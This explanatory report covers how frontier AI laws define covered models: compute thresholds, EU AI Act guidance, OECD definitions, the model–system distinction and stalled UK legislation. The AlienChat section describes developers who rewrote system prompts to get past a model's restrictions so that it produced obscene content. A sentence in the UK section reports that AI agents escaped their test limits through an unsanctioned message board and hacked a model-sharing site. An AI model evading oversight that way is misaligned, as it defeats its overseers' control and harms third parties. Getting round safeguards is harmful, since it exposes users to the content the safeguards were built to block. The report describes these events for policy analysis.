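# Binding laws for the most capable general-purpose AI: definitions, uncertainty and flexibility

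## What frontier AI laws try to single out

Frontier AI laws are binding rules that apply only to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. The European Union has such rules within its much wider AI Act of 2024, California and New York have passed narrower statutes, and other governments have drafted or promised their own. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and behind it the next, even if the model itself doesn't change. This shifting meaning is harder to handle in a statute than in everyday speech, because a company needs to know whether the law covers its model before a regulator or court decides.

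### One model, many products

Before ChatGPT, regulators mostly dealt with AI that did one job, such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), developers build such a program by training it on examples of the task, each paired with the right answer, until it reproduces the answers. They then test it on examples held back from training and count the mistakes. A lender that later wants to screen job applicants usually needs another program.

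Developers of a general-purpose model start without a task of that kind. They take enormous quantities of text, hide words from it and train the model to fill the gaps, a method called self-supervision because the text supplies its own answers. To guess well across arbitrary sentences, the model needs some internal representation of how words relate to one another, and that representation turns out to serve for work nobody trained it to do, from drafting contracts to debugging code. Other companies can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of their own, and they can do so without knowing how the original developer built it. (The model is only the trained component. With an interface, filters or tools around it, it becomes part of an AI system.)

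Governments could regulate only what people do with AI, as employment law already does for discriminatory hiring decisions, whatever software was involved. Some also regulate the models themselves, partly because many products are built on one model and the companies selling them depend on its developer for information. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify the AI Act's documentation duties on this basis, since a company that builds on someone else's model cannot meet its own obligations without understanding what the model can do. Training also determines much of what a model can do before any product is built on it. If a model can give someone real help in making a biological weapon, every seller of a product built on it would have to block that help separately. There are also far fewer developers than sellers.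 *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI showing that, by June 2025, 12 developers accounted for all 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the size where the EU's strictest duties begin.

Wang and colleagues think that regulating the model is usually a mistake. A rule for the model has to cover children's stories, legal drafting and computer code, which have no harm in common. The rule therefore ends up resting on technical properties these uses share, such as the model's size or the computation behind it, which are poorly matched to the harms. Testing is also harder, because there is no single task with right answers to test against, and a model's behaviour changes with each company's fine-tuning and prompting. Companies may also evade the rule by switching techniques. When EU law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology,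 seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that induce random mutations, which gave them commercially desirable traits outside the rules.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless accept rules aimed at the technology when rules on its uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harm. One of their candidates is catastrophic misuse, such as help with engineering a pandemic. The disagreement is therefore narrower for laws confined to the frontier, which mainly address severe risks, than for the EU's lower tier of duties, which covers ordinary general-purpose models and deals with documentation and copyright. The argument about dependent companies has to justify those duties by itself.

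### Counting training compute

A law that applies to a model before anyone has used it must rely on something that can be measured by then. Most such laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies.

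The scientific case for counting operations goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models, the largest about two million times the size of the smallest, and measured each one's error in predicting text. The error fell smoothly as the model, the data and the compute grew, and these trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. The shape of the model hardly mattered. With model size and data in the best proportion, the error varied as compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11 percent. The weak point of compute as a legal measure is the inference from better text prediction to greater danger.

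The usual estimate for a language model needs two numbers. One is the count of parameters, *P*, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the count of training tokens, *D*, a token being a word or a piece of one. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. Two operations plus four makes six for each parameter and each token:

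*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^22 FLOP. This is just under 10^23, above which the Commission will normally treat a model that generates language as general-purpose. The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, which brings the extra safety duties, begins above 10^25, and the California and New York definitions of a frontier model begin above 10^26. Trained on the same text, a model would need about 111 billion parameters to reach 10^25 and about 1.1 trillion to reach 10^26.

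The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so for them *P* should count only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's upper line.

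A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they actually reached. The last factor is the hardest to pin down, and Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. In *Thomson* (2026), developers applied the Commission's hardware method to their own models. For the larger model, measured values gave 2.2 times as much compute as a flat assumption of 30 percent, but even the higher figure, 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, was well below the 10^25 threshold that concerned them. The two methods can also give very different figures for models of the same size. *UberWeb* uses the formula to put a Llama model with 1 billion parameters at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The European Commission, working from chip-hours and an assumed 50 percent, puts an unnamed model with 1 billion parameters at 6.5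 × 10^23, twelve times as much.

### Binding law and voluntary commitments

Companies made promises about frontier models before most legislatures acted. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the UK government published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Under such policies, as Rijo describes them, a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and compares the results with thresholds it has set for itself. Government bodies in Britain and the United States also test models before release, by agreement with the developers.

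All of this is voluntary, so a company can rewrite its own thresholds and no authority can fine it for doing so. A binding law can require similar work, but failing to do it has legal consequences. California's statute, for instance, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Definitions also matter much more in a statute, because it can cover a company that never signed a commitment and doesn't know the law applies to it.

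The EU combines binding duties with non-binding documents. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing them with fines. The Commission's guidelines are not binding and give its own reading of the Act. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider (the EU's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) would be rash to ignore them. A code of practice, which sets out one accepted way to meet the duties, is optional. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that declines to follow the code must argue that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission then judges the argument.

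### Three kinds of uncertainty

Halden, an invented company with thirty employees and an office in Rotterdam, has trained the 1-billion-parameter model from the example above on 15 trillion tokens. It wants to sell access to the model across the EU.

Halden's first uncertainty is whether the law applies to it. Its estimate of 9 × 10^22 FLOP is 10 percent below the Commission's indicative criterion of 10^23. But the Commission asks only for estimates accurate to within 30 percent, and that margin around Halden's figure runs from 6.3 × 10^22 to 1.17 × 10^23, which includes the criterion. Even a perfect measurement would not settle the question, because the criterion is only indicative. A model below it can still count as general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile, and one above it may not count if it does only a narrow job. Real developers have also had to make this judgment. *EngGPT2*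 (2026) reports 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP for its language model, little more than half the criterion, but still classes the model as general-purpose.

Suppose Halden does the same. It now faces uncertainty about duties: it accepts that it is covered but does not know what would count as compliance. It must have a copyright policy that uses "state-of-the-art technologies" to identify which rights holders have reserved their works, and it may not know whether the filter it bought last spring qualifies. The code of practice may help, but if Halden prefers its own method, it will learn whether that method was adequate when the Commission assesses it.

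Halden also faces uncertainty about change, because it is planning a larger model and must choose its size before knowing what the threshold will be when training ends. The Commission has said that it will review the guidelines whenever experience, technology or the market requires it, and that it may amend or withdraw them. It already moved the threshold once, between its consultation in spring 2025 and the final text that July, after deciding that several small research models in its reference set did not represent what the Act should cover.

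A more precise numerical threshold would reduce uncertainty about what the law covers. But in a fast-moving field, such a threshold needs regular revision, which adds to uncertainty about how the law will change. Legal scholars have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in more ordinary subjects than AI.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The rule is clear but crude, because it penalises a careful driver who exceeds the limit on an empty road but not a reckless one who does 95 in fog. The standard can deal with both, but drivers cannot be certain what it requires until a court has reviewed their driving.

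Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explained the contrast in terms of timing and cost. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, which is expensive for the lawmakers. A standard gets its content afterwards, so it costs little to write but is expensive to use, because each person has to work out what it means and an adjudicator then has to apply it to past conduct. People are also more likely to comply when they can find out at low cost what the law requires. Kaplow treated a law's complexity as a separate question. A compute threshold is a very simple rule, but a long list of dangerous capabilities, fixed in advance, would also be a rule and could be less crude.

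On Kaplow's reasoning, a rule is worth the effort of drafting when many people face the same question. The Commission defends its lower threshold on similar grounds: many companies must work out whether they provide a general-purpose model, so the conditions should be simple to check. This defence is weaker at the frontier, where a dozen or so large developers can pay for legal advice and a regulator could examine their models one at a time. The AI Act combines a standard with a rule for its upper tier. The underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge describes as a standard left broad on purpose because lawmakers expected it to evolve. The 10^25 figure adds a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a model above it is assumed to meet the test unless its provider shows otherwise.

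Rapid growth in training compute makes both options worse. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a doubling time of about six months for frontier systems, which is nearly the same rate. At 4.4-fold a year, compute increases tenfold, the gap between the EU's threshold and California's, in about 19 months. A legislature can easily spend that long on one bill. A standard that refers to "the most advanced models" stays current without amendment, but whether it covers a company then depends on what rivals release. By the time a court has decided whether a model was among the most advanced, its developer may have withdrawn it, and the decision will be a poor guide to its successor.

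The obvious remedy is to have somebody update the rule. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want ways to adapt them, including by replacing the metric itself if compute stops being useful. Shavell's (2008) economic analysis of when legal rules should change gives a reason for restraint, which is that society may gain less from changing a rule once people have complied with it. If the EU raised its upper threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, providers between the two figures would already have paid for their evaluations and security, so the change would save them only the running costs. The full saving would go to companies that had not yet reached the old threshold.

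## How the definition of AI sets the outer boundary

A compute threshold applies only to something the law already treats as AI, so legislators need a broader definition of AI first. Many have borrowed one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its current definition covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, provided they can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. Under the definition, AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

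Any chatbot that runs on a frontier model easily meets this description. It is harder to tell whether the wording covers a company's twenty-year-old scoring software. The definition poses a different problem for frontier developers because it describes a whole system, while frontier laws mostly put their duties on whoever made the model inside it.

### Which software the words cover

Whether software counts as AI under this definition depends mainly on whether it infers. A payroll program multiplies hours by a rate, following steps that a programmer wrote out, so it infers nothing. A spam filter qualifies because it sorts new emails using a pattern it learned from labelled ones. But software can qualify without learning from data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU AI Act's nearly identical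 definition, also include programs that reason from facts and rules supplied by human experts, such as early systems for medical diagnosis. People wrote those rules too, but the program combines them to reach conclusions about new patients.

As the Commission reads it, the autonomy requirement excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that does nothing until someone types a question still has some independence, as long as nobody specifies the answer.

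The AI Act says that an AI system "may" be adaptive, meaning that it keeps learning in use and so may later produce a different result from the same input. Because this property is optional, it doesn't exclude any system from the definition. If it were required, the definition would leave out many language models, whose parameters usually stay fixed after release.

Whether software meets the definition of AI depends partly on its outputs. The Commission puts a sales dashboard outside the definition if it charts totals and trends without recommending which products to promote. Software that forecasts next month's sales is harder to classify, and the answer depends on how it makes the forecast.

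### From the OECD to the AI Act

The OECD's 2019 definition described an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. The 2023 revision made inference central, added "content" to the outputs and allowed for implicit objectives, which a system may learn from its training data without anyone stating them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces how this text reached EU law. The Commission adapted the 2019 version for its 2021 proposal. The OECD then revised its definition with the EU negotiations in mind, and the final Act moved towards the revised wording. The Act made one substantive change by including autonomy in the definition, where the OECD only observes that systems vary in autonomy. The Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition.

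The 2021 proposal had also listed the techniques that counted as AI, including statistical approaches. The final Act dropped the list, which left many businesses unsure whether software they had used for decades counted as AI. Linear regression, for example, fits a line through past data and uses it to make predictions, which a literal reading of the definition would treat as inferring outputs from inputs.

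The European Commission approved draft guidelines on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition took effect, and formally adopted them that July. The guidelines are meant to exclude several kinds of simple software. They class databases, ordinary spreadsheets and programs that calculate a survey average as "basic data processing". A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average is too simple to count as AI under the guidelines, even if it technically counts as machine learning. The guidelines also exclude chess programs that search through possible moves using hand-written scoring rules, and software that only speeds up established optimisation methods. They list linear and logistic regression among these methods.

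These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission calls inference the indispensable condition that separates AI from other software, yet it excludes some systems that it admits can infer. It excludes them because they do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats a method's long use as one sign of this, although the Act has no such test. The chess program is also hard to classify, because the guidelines elsewhere list search methods among the techniques that make a system AI.

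A bank might score loan applicants with a logistic regression trained on past loans, each labelled repaid or defaulted. The guidelines mention logistic regression in a way that suggests the Act doesn't cover the bank's system, but they also treat learning from labelled examples as an AI technique. The distinction matters to the bank because the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk if the system counts as AI.

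The European Commission's guidelines settle the easiest cases, such as a spreadsheet, which falls outside the definition. They give no exhaustive list of AI systems, so the bank's system has to be assessed individually. Like the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, they are not binding and may change. However, less depends on the definition than its breadth suggests, because the Act imposes no duties on most AI systems.

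### The UK's two characteristics

Britain has no general statutory definition of AI. The government's white paper of March 2023 described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, and left existing regulators to apply the description in their own fields. The words resemble the OECD's, but adaptivity has a different meaning in the white paper, where it comes from being trained, once or continually. A trained system finds patterns that people cannot easily see, and may make inferences its programmers did not foresee. A language model with fixed parameters is therefore adaptive in the British sense, even though it learns nothing after release. The Commission counts a medical program running on hand-written rules as AI, but the program is hard to call adaptive in the British sense, since nobody trained it.

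The main argument for this approach is that it is flexible. The government argued that rigid definitions soon go out of date, and that it did not need one because it was not creating blanket rules for particular technologies. The approach also focuses on the two characteristics that make AI hard to regulate. Adaptivity makes a result hard to explain, and autonomy makes it hard to decide who is responsible.

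The drawback is that regulators may read the same two words differently. Suppose a company sells similar regression software to lenders and to recruiters. A financial regulator might call it AI because it learned from data and approves loans without a person involved, while a regulator concerned with hiring might see it as ordinary statistics that a manager consults. The supplier would then have to treat the software as AI when selling to lenders but not when selling to recruiters. This inconsistency is tolerable while the description only guides regulators in using powers they already have, but it would be much less tolerable in a statute that fines companies for failing to register or report.

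### Where a model ends and a system begins

Frontier laws regulate models, so they also need a definition of an AI model, which the OECD's wording doesn't supply. To find one, Sun and colleagues searched academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a term such as "definition" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym, and kept 37 of the 896 results after screening. They also manually reviewed more than 80 official, standards and policy documents. Across both searches they counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, with some entries counted twice. Many of the model definitions describe a model only as part of a system, or define a sub-type without defining the basic term. The AI Act, for example, defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model. The search relied mostly on English-language material, so other legal traditions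 may define models more clearly.

Part of the confusion over the word "model" dates back to the OECD's early framework, which came from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a model is a program's picture of the outside world. It might predict that food in a closed fridge is going off, and another part of the program would decide what to do about it. A modern language model also does much of the deciding. The OECD broadened the word to cover this, and by 2024 its explanatory memorandum used "model" for a component of a system, a representation of something, and any function that turns inputs into outputs. The ambiguity did little harm there because the memorandum deliberately left liability aside, but it has legal consequences in the AI Act, which gives model providers and system providers different duties.

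For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of "trained parameters and their architecture", where the architecture is the exact computation that applies the parameters to an input. A system is one or more models together with an interface, the configuration that connects them and any other components. The table shows how these definitions apply to the parts of a typical chatbot.

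| Part of the product | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | They are the trained parameters |
| Adapter, a small set of parameters added by fine-tuning | Yes | It is trained and cannot work alone |
| System prompt, the standing instructions given to the model | No | It is text |
| Documents the chatbot looks up while answering | No | They are data consulted during use |
| Filter that blocks words on a list | No | It has no trained parameters |
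| Filter that is itself a trained classifier | Sometimes | It has trained parameters, but its role in producing the answer varies |

Halden, the invented Rotterdam company, could use these definitions to sort its customers. A customer that writes a system prompt has not changed Halden's model, while one that trains an adapter has changed it and might become a provider itself. The definitions do not settle the harder question of how large a change creates a new model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while much heavier training may alter its behaviour less.

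Developers' own labels do little to distinguish models from systems. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4, whereas Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters in the product around the model. Sun and colleagues argue that a company that sells a bundle containing a model still has a model provider's duties.

### Who produced the AlienChat conversations?

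Two Chinese criminal cases show what can depend on the distinction. AlienChat was a companion app that connected its users to another company's language model. According to the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) report *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), the app had more than 24,000 paying users and took 3.63 million yuan in membership fees. Examiners sampled 12,495 conversations from 150 of those users and classed 3,618, or 29 percent, as obscene. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two of the people behind the app of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years and the other to eighteen months.

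The defendants argued that the language model could already write obscene material and that their app merely exposed this ability. The court looked at the system prompts they had written and revised to get past the model's restrictions, which let the app produce obscene replies continuously. In the terms proposed by Sun and colleagues, the defendants had changed the system but not the model. The court held them responsible rather than the model's developer.

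The lawyers had more trouble deciding whether the offence was producing obscene material or disseminating it. 刘 (2026) reports in the Beijing News article *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* that the police referred the main defendant for producing it, but prosecutors charged him with disseminating it. The choice is connected to the technical dispute, because if the model produced the conversations, the app's developers had arguably only passed them on. The appeal court adjourned a hearing in January 2026, partly to consider whether independent experts should explain the technology. On 3 December 2026 it convicted both defendants of "producing and disseminating" and left the sentences unchanged.

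A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, had meanwhile reached a similar result over a service that also generated images. The Legal Daily (法治日报) report *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) says that six developers had rewritten system prompts and set up characters to steer the conversation. The judge said that a generative model with built-in safety filters is not in itself a criminal tool. Users chose the characters and typed the requests, but only within a framework that the developers controlled. She also said the developers had "trained" the model into such a tool. Writing a system prompt is not training in the technical sense, so if a court read the word her way, a statute that put duties on whoever trains a model could wrongly cover people who only write prompts.

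Both courts applied ordinary obscenity law and asked who controlled the output, so neither needed a legal definition of an AI model. Clearer terms would probably have shortened the argument without changing the verdicts. They would matter more in a case where an app passed requests to a model with neutral instructions and no changes, because the app's operator could argue much more plausibly that the model's developer was at fault.

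### Rules for a class that nobody defines

Many laws and policies on general-purpose AI do not define it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers nineteen countries and the EU, leaving out the United States and China because the frontier developers are based there. As of 30 July 2026, the study had identified 101 relevant instruments (laws, official guidance, strategies and bills), of which 59, or 58 percent, did not define general-purpose AI or something equivalent. The other 42 contained 52 definitions in total, since some had more than one.

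These figures depend on the counting rules. Schwab and colleagues counted definitions of recognised sub-types, such as generative AI, but not definitions of AI in general, so a definition copied from the OECD did not count. Mentioning generative AI without defining it did not count either. An instrument with no definition could still enter the study if it dealt with risks specific to general-purpose models, such as loss of control or AI voice cloning.

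That last rule makes the 58 percent look worse than it is, because a ban on faked sexual images can describe the forbidden image without defining the model that made it. Another rule has the opposite effect. Twelve of the 42 instruments with a definition only define generative AI by what it produces, and don't mention generality, scale or capability. Excluding those twelve raises the share of instruments without a definition to 66 percent.

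The pattern is most awkward in binding law, where 15 of the 20 instruments impose obligations without defining the class, compared with 44 of the 81 others. The five exceptions are the EU AI Act, South Korea's framework act and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. Britain has six definitions, none in binding law.

The 52 definitions also treat models and systems inconsistently. About half describe a model, but eight use the word "system" while listing properties of a model, and another eight refer only to "AI" or "technology". The EU is the only jurisdiction in the sample that separates models from systems in binding law. Elsewhere, a company may not be able to tell whether a rule applies to training a model, selling a product that uses it, or both.

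Of the seventeen jurisdictions with at least one definition, fifteen identify the technology by a written description, by the kind of content it produces, or by both. Providers there have to judge whether the definition fits their model. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger, such as a compute threshold, and allow the authorities to designate a model.

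## The United Kingdom: a binding law promised and not passed

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up a government institute to test the most capable models. By December 2026 it still had no statute aimed at the developers of those models, although Conservative and Labour ministers had both said one would be needed. Official documents describe the models the government worries about in several ways, but a developer cannot treat any of these descriptions as the test a future law will use.

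### The case made in February 2024

The fullest official argument for a British law came from the last Conservative government. In 2023 it decided to leave AI to existing regulators, each applying shared principles in its own field. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a response to the consultation on that plan, kept this arrangement for most AI but made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the developers of highly capable general-purpose models. It argued that such a model has uses in every field, so no single regulator is responsible for it, and a flaw in it can harm several industries at once.

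The department gave the example of an invented accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, that buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, who brings a discrimination claim, and an investigation finds that the tool is biased. The software company had built it on a foreign developer's model that had been trained on biased employment records. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable and, in limited circumstances, the software company. It would be difficult to hold the model's developer liable, even if it was best able to prevent the bias.

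The department divided advanced AI into three categories. Highly capable general-purpose AI covered models that are useful for many kinds of work and whose abilities match or exceed those of "today's most advanced models". Highly capable narrow AI covered models that meet the same standard within a particular field, such as biology. Agentic AI covered systems that can competently complete long tasks with many steps, using tools such as a coding environment or the internet. The department proposed new duties only for developers in the general-purpose category, because existing regulation covered them least. It thought existing regulators could probably deal with narrow models, but did not rule out adding duties for their developers later.

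These were working categories for a policy paper and would be hard to use in a statute. Two describe models and the third describes systems, so an assistant that runs on a frontier model and books its user's travel belongs to two categories. It is also unclear which capabilities count in the comparison with the most advanced models. Suppose one developer has the best model for writing software and another has the best model for biology. Neither qualifies if a model must match its rivals at everything, but many cheaper models also qualify if matching them at a few tasks is enough. The department also did not explain whether a developer's duties would end once its model fell behind the frontier.

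To define which models the law would cover, the department proposed "dynamic thresholds" that the government could change quickly. These would be based on forecasts of a model's capabilities, using training compute and capability benchmarking as proxies. Capability benchmarking means testing models in particular areas of risk to find where high capability brings high danger. The department thought that the two proxies together predicted capabilities reasonably well for the time being, but that the law might need a range of thresholds.

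The department gave no figures and did not settle how to combine the proxies, which greatly affects which models the law would cover. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one and get high test scores with relatively little compute. If a model must pass both the compute and test-score thresholds, the law does not cover this one. If passing either is enough, the law covers it, but also covers a huge, mediocre model. The department listed the design of a "compound threshold" among its open questions. It also asked how to give companies regulatory certainty while keeping the regime adaptable, but did not answer.

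The department set demanding conditions for legislating. Ministers would have to decide that existing safeguards were no longer adequate and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. They would also have to identify targeted measures to reduce those risks, and doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. Finally, they would need to be confident that binding measures would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

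The government was cautious because a law passed too early might miss the real risks or soon be out of date. But a developer could not use these conditions to predict when a law would come, because each depends on a minister's judgement and none has a date or a measurable trigger. The last condition is especially hard to meet, because the best evidence that a binding measure works usually comes from trying it.

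### From the King's Speech to the cyber bill

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, ministers promised to seek appropriate legislation for those developers. The list of bills published with the speech did not include one on AI.

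In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a bill would make developers' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. It would also give the government's testing institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), more independence from ministers. This was the clearest indication companies had received of who the law would cover, because the obvious candidates were the developers that had already signed the agreements. But it left unclear how a new developer, or an existing one that had never signed, would come under the rules.

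Ministers described the bill's subject differently in 2025. The House of Lords heard that the bill would leave existing uses of AI to specialist regulators and look instead at "artificial general intelligence and the emergence of new, cutting-edge AI", according to the debate reproduced on Parallel Parliament's page *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had defined artificial general intelligence as a theoretical form of AI that equals or exceeds people across most economically valuable work. A developer could reasonably have concluded in 2025 that its models were not yet in that class, but it would have found it much harder to decide whether they were "cutting-edge".

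The government repeatedly delayed the bill. Ministers reportedly held it back in early 2025 partly to avoid a clash with the new Trump administration, and by that summer they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. The plan to require testing before release reportedly lapsed while Keir Starmer was still prime minister. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied that regulation of the "vast majority" of AI systems should deal with how people use them, and that AISI's job was to build evidence about the risks. He did not say what should happen to the rest, which would include frontier models.

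Some parliamentarians were losing patience. In a Lords debate on 4 June, a peer called for the government's AI principles to be backed by statute, and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, describing the government's approach as chronically insufficient (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in 2026, and responsibility for AI moved as well. Narayan became a minister attending Cabinet, with a post spanning the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance*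 (2026) what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her second question was close to one of the previous government's conditions for legislating.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also wrote to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He ruled nothing out, so a company planning its next model could not tell from his reply whether to expect a licensing system, a reporting duty or no new law.

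Narayan was more specific on 12 October in the ministerial statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He told the Commons that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own models. He announced stronger government cyber defences that would use frontier AI, and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He also said he would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, could protect essential services from emerging AI threats, and within a week the government had turned that idea into an amendment.

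### Reaching developers through their customers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy and transport, to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. Certain digital services, including online search engines, have similar duties. The bill was not designed as an AI law, and it was unclear whether it covered companies that provide language models, so peers asked the government directly.

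Beeban Kidron and Tim Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of digital services. Their explanatory note, published by the UK Parliament, describes this as a probing amendment, a kind that members table mainly to make a minister explain the text. They wanted to know whether the existing definition included generative models, AI agents and large language models. Their wording would have settled that doubt by covering almost any AI product or service, including a spam filter sold online, because it had no threshold for size or capability.

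Clement-Jones also proposed a more ambitious scheme. Another UK Parliament list of his amendments refers to a new clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for AISI. This would have made AISI something like a regulator, a role the government had expressly denied it in 2024. Companies could also have asked AISI what the law covered, whereas a list of products in a statute gives them no authority to consult.

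The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October 2026. The amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's trade news report *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical commentary in the online magazine UnHerd, describes much wider powers. She writes that the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, and could sanction those that did not comply. She attributes the clause's reach to the bill's category of critical suppliers. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, or a product built on an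 open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), both the model and its developer could come within the bill.

As introduced in November 2025, the bill allowed a regulator to designate a supplier as critical if trouble with the supplier's computer systems could disrupt an essential service seriously enough to affect the economy or daily life. That test depends on the customer and on what would happen if the supply failed, not on training compute or a comparison with the most advanced models.

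This can produce results that a frontier law would not. Halden, the small company in Rotterdam, has a model with 1 billion parameters. The 2024 proposal would not have covered it because it falls far short of the most advanced models. But suppose a British electricity network uses the model to sort fault reports and decide where to send engineers. If a failure could prolong a power cut in a city, a regulator might have grounds to treat Halden as a critical supplier, while a far more capable model used only for writing novels could remain outside the law. This result is sensible for a law meant to protect electricity supplies, but such a law is a poor way to find the models most likely to help someone build a weapon.

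A developer can partly work out whether it meets the supplier test. It knows which essential services it has contracts with, and it can ask them what would happen if its model stopped working. But it may never learn that an electricity network has downloaded its open-weight model, or that a software company has put the model inside a product for hospitals. Smith's reading would include developers in that position. Designation offers some protection against accidental breaches, since a regulator has to name a supplier before the duties of a critical supplier apply. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether a regulator will designate the company and what the company will then have to do.

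The second of these will remain open until ministers write the secondary legislation. Smith objects that the government introduced such broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, which probably leaves a debate on 26 October as the only real chance to examine them. Peers had already shown concern about smaller delegations in the same bill. One amendment on the UK Parliament list, following advice from the Lords committee that reviews delegated powers, would have stopped ministers from using regulations to change what official reports on the cyber rules must cover. The October amendment leaves far more for ministers to decide later, and developers cannot plan for inspection and testing rules that ministers have not yet written.

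### An emergency power over data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who also wants a ban on superintelligence, had tried to use the same bill to let ministers stop dangerous AI. In *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), he proposed a new clause for what he called an "AI security or operational emergency". The Commons had not considered the clause by early June 2026.

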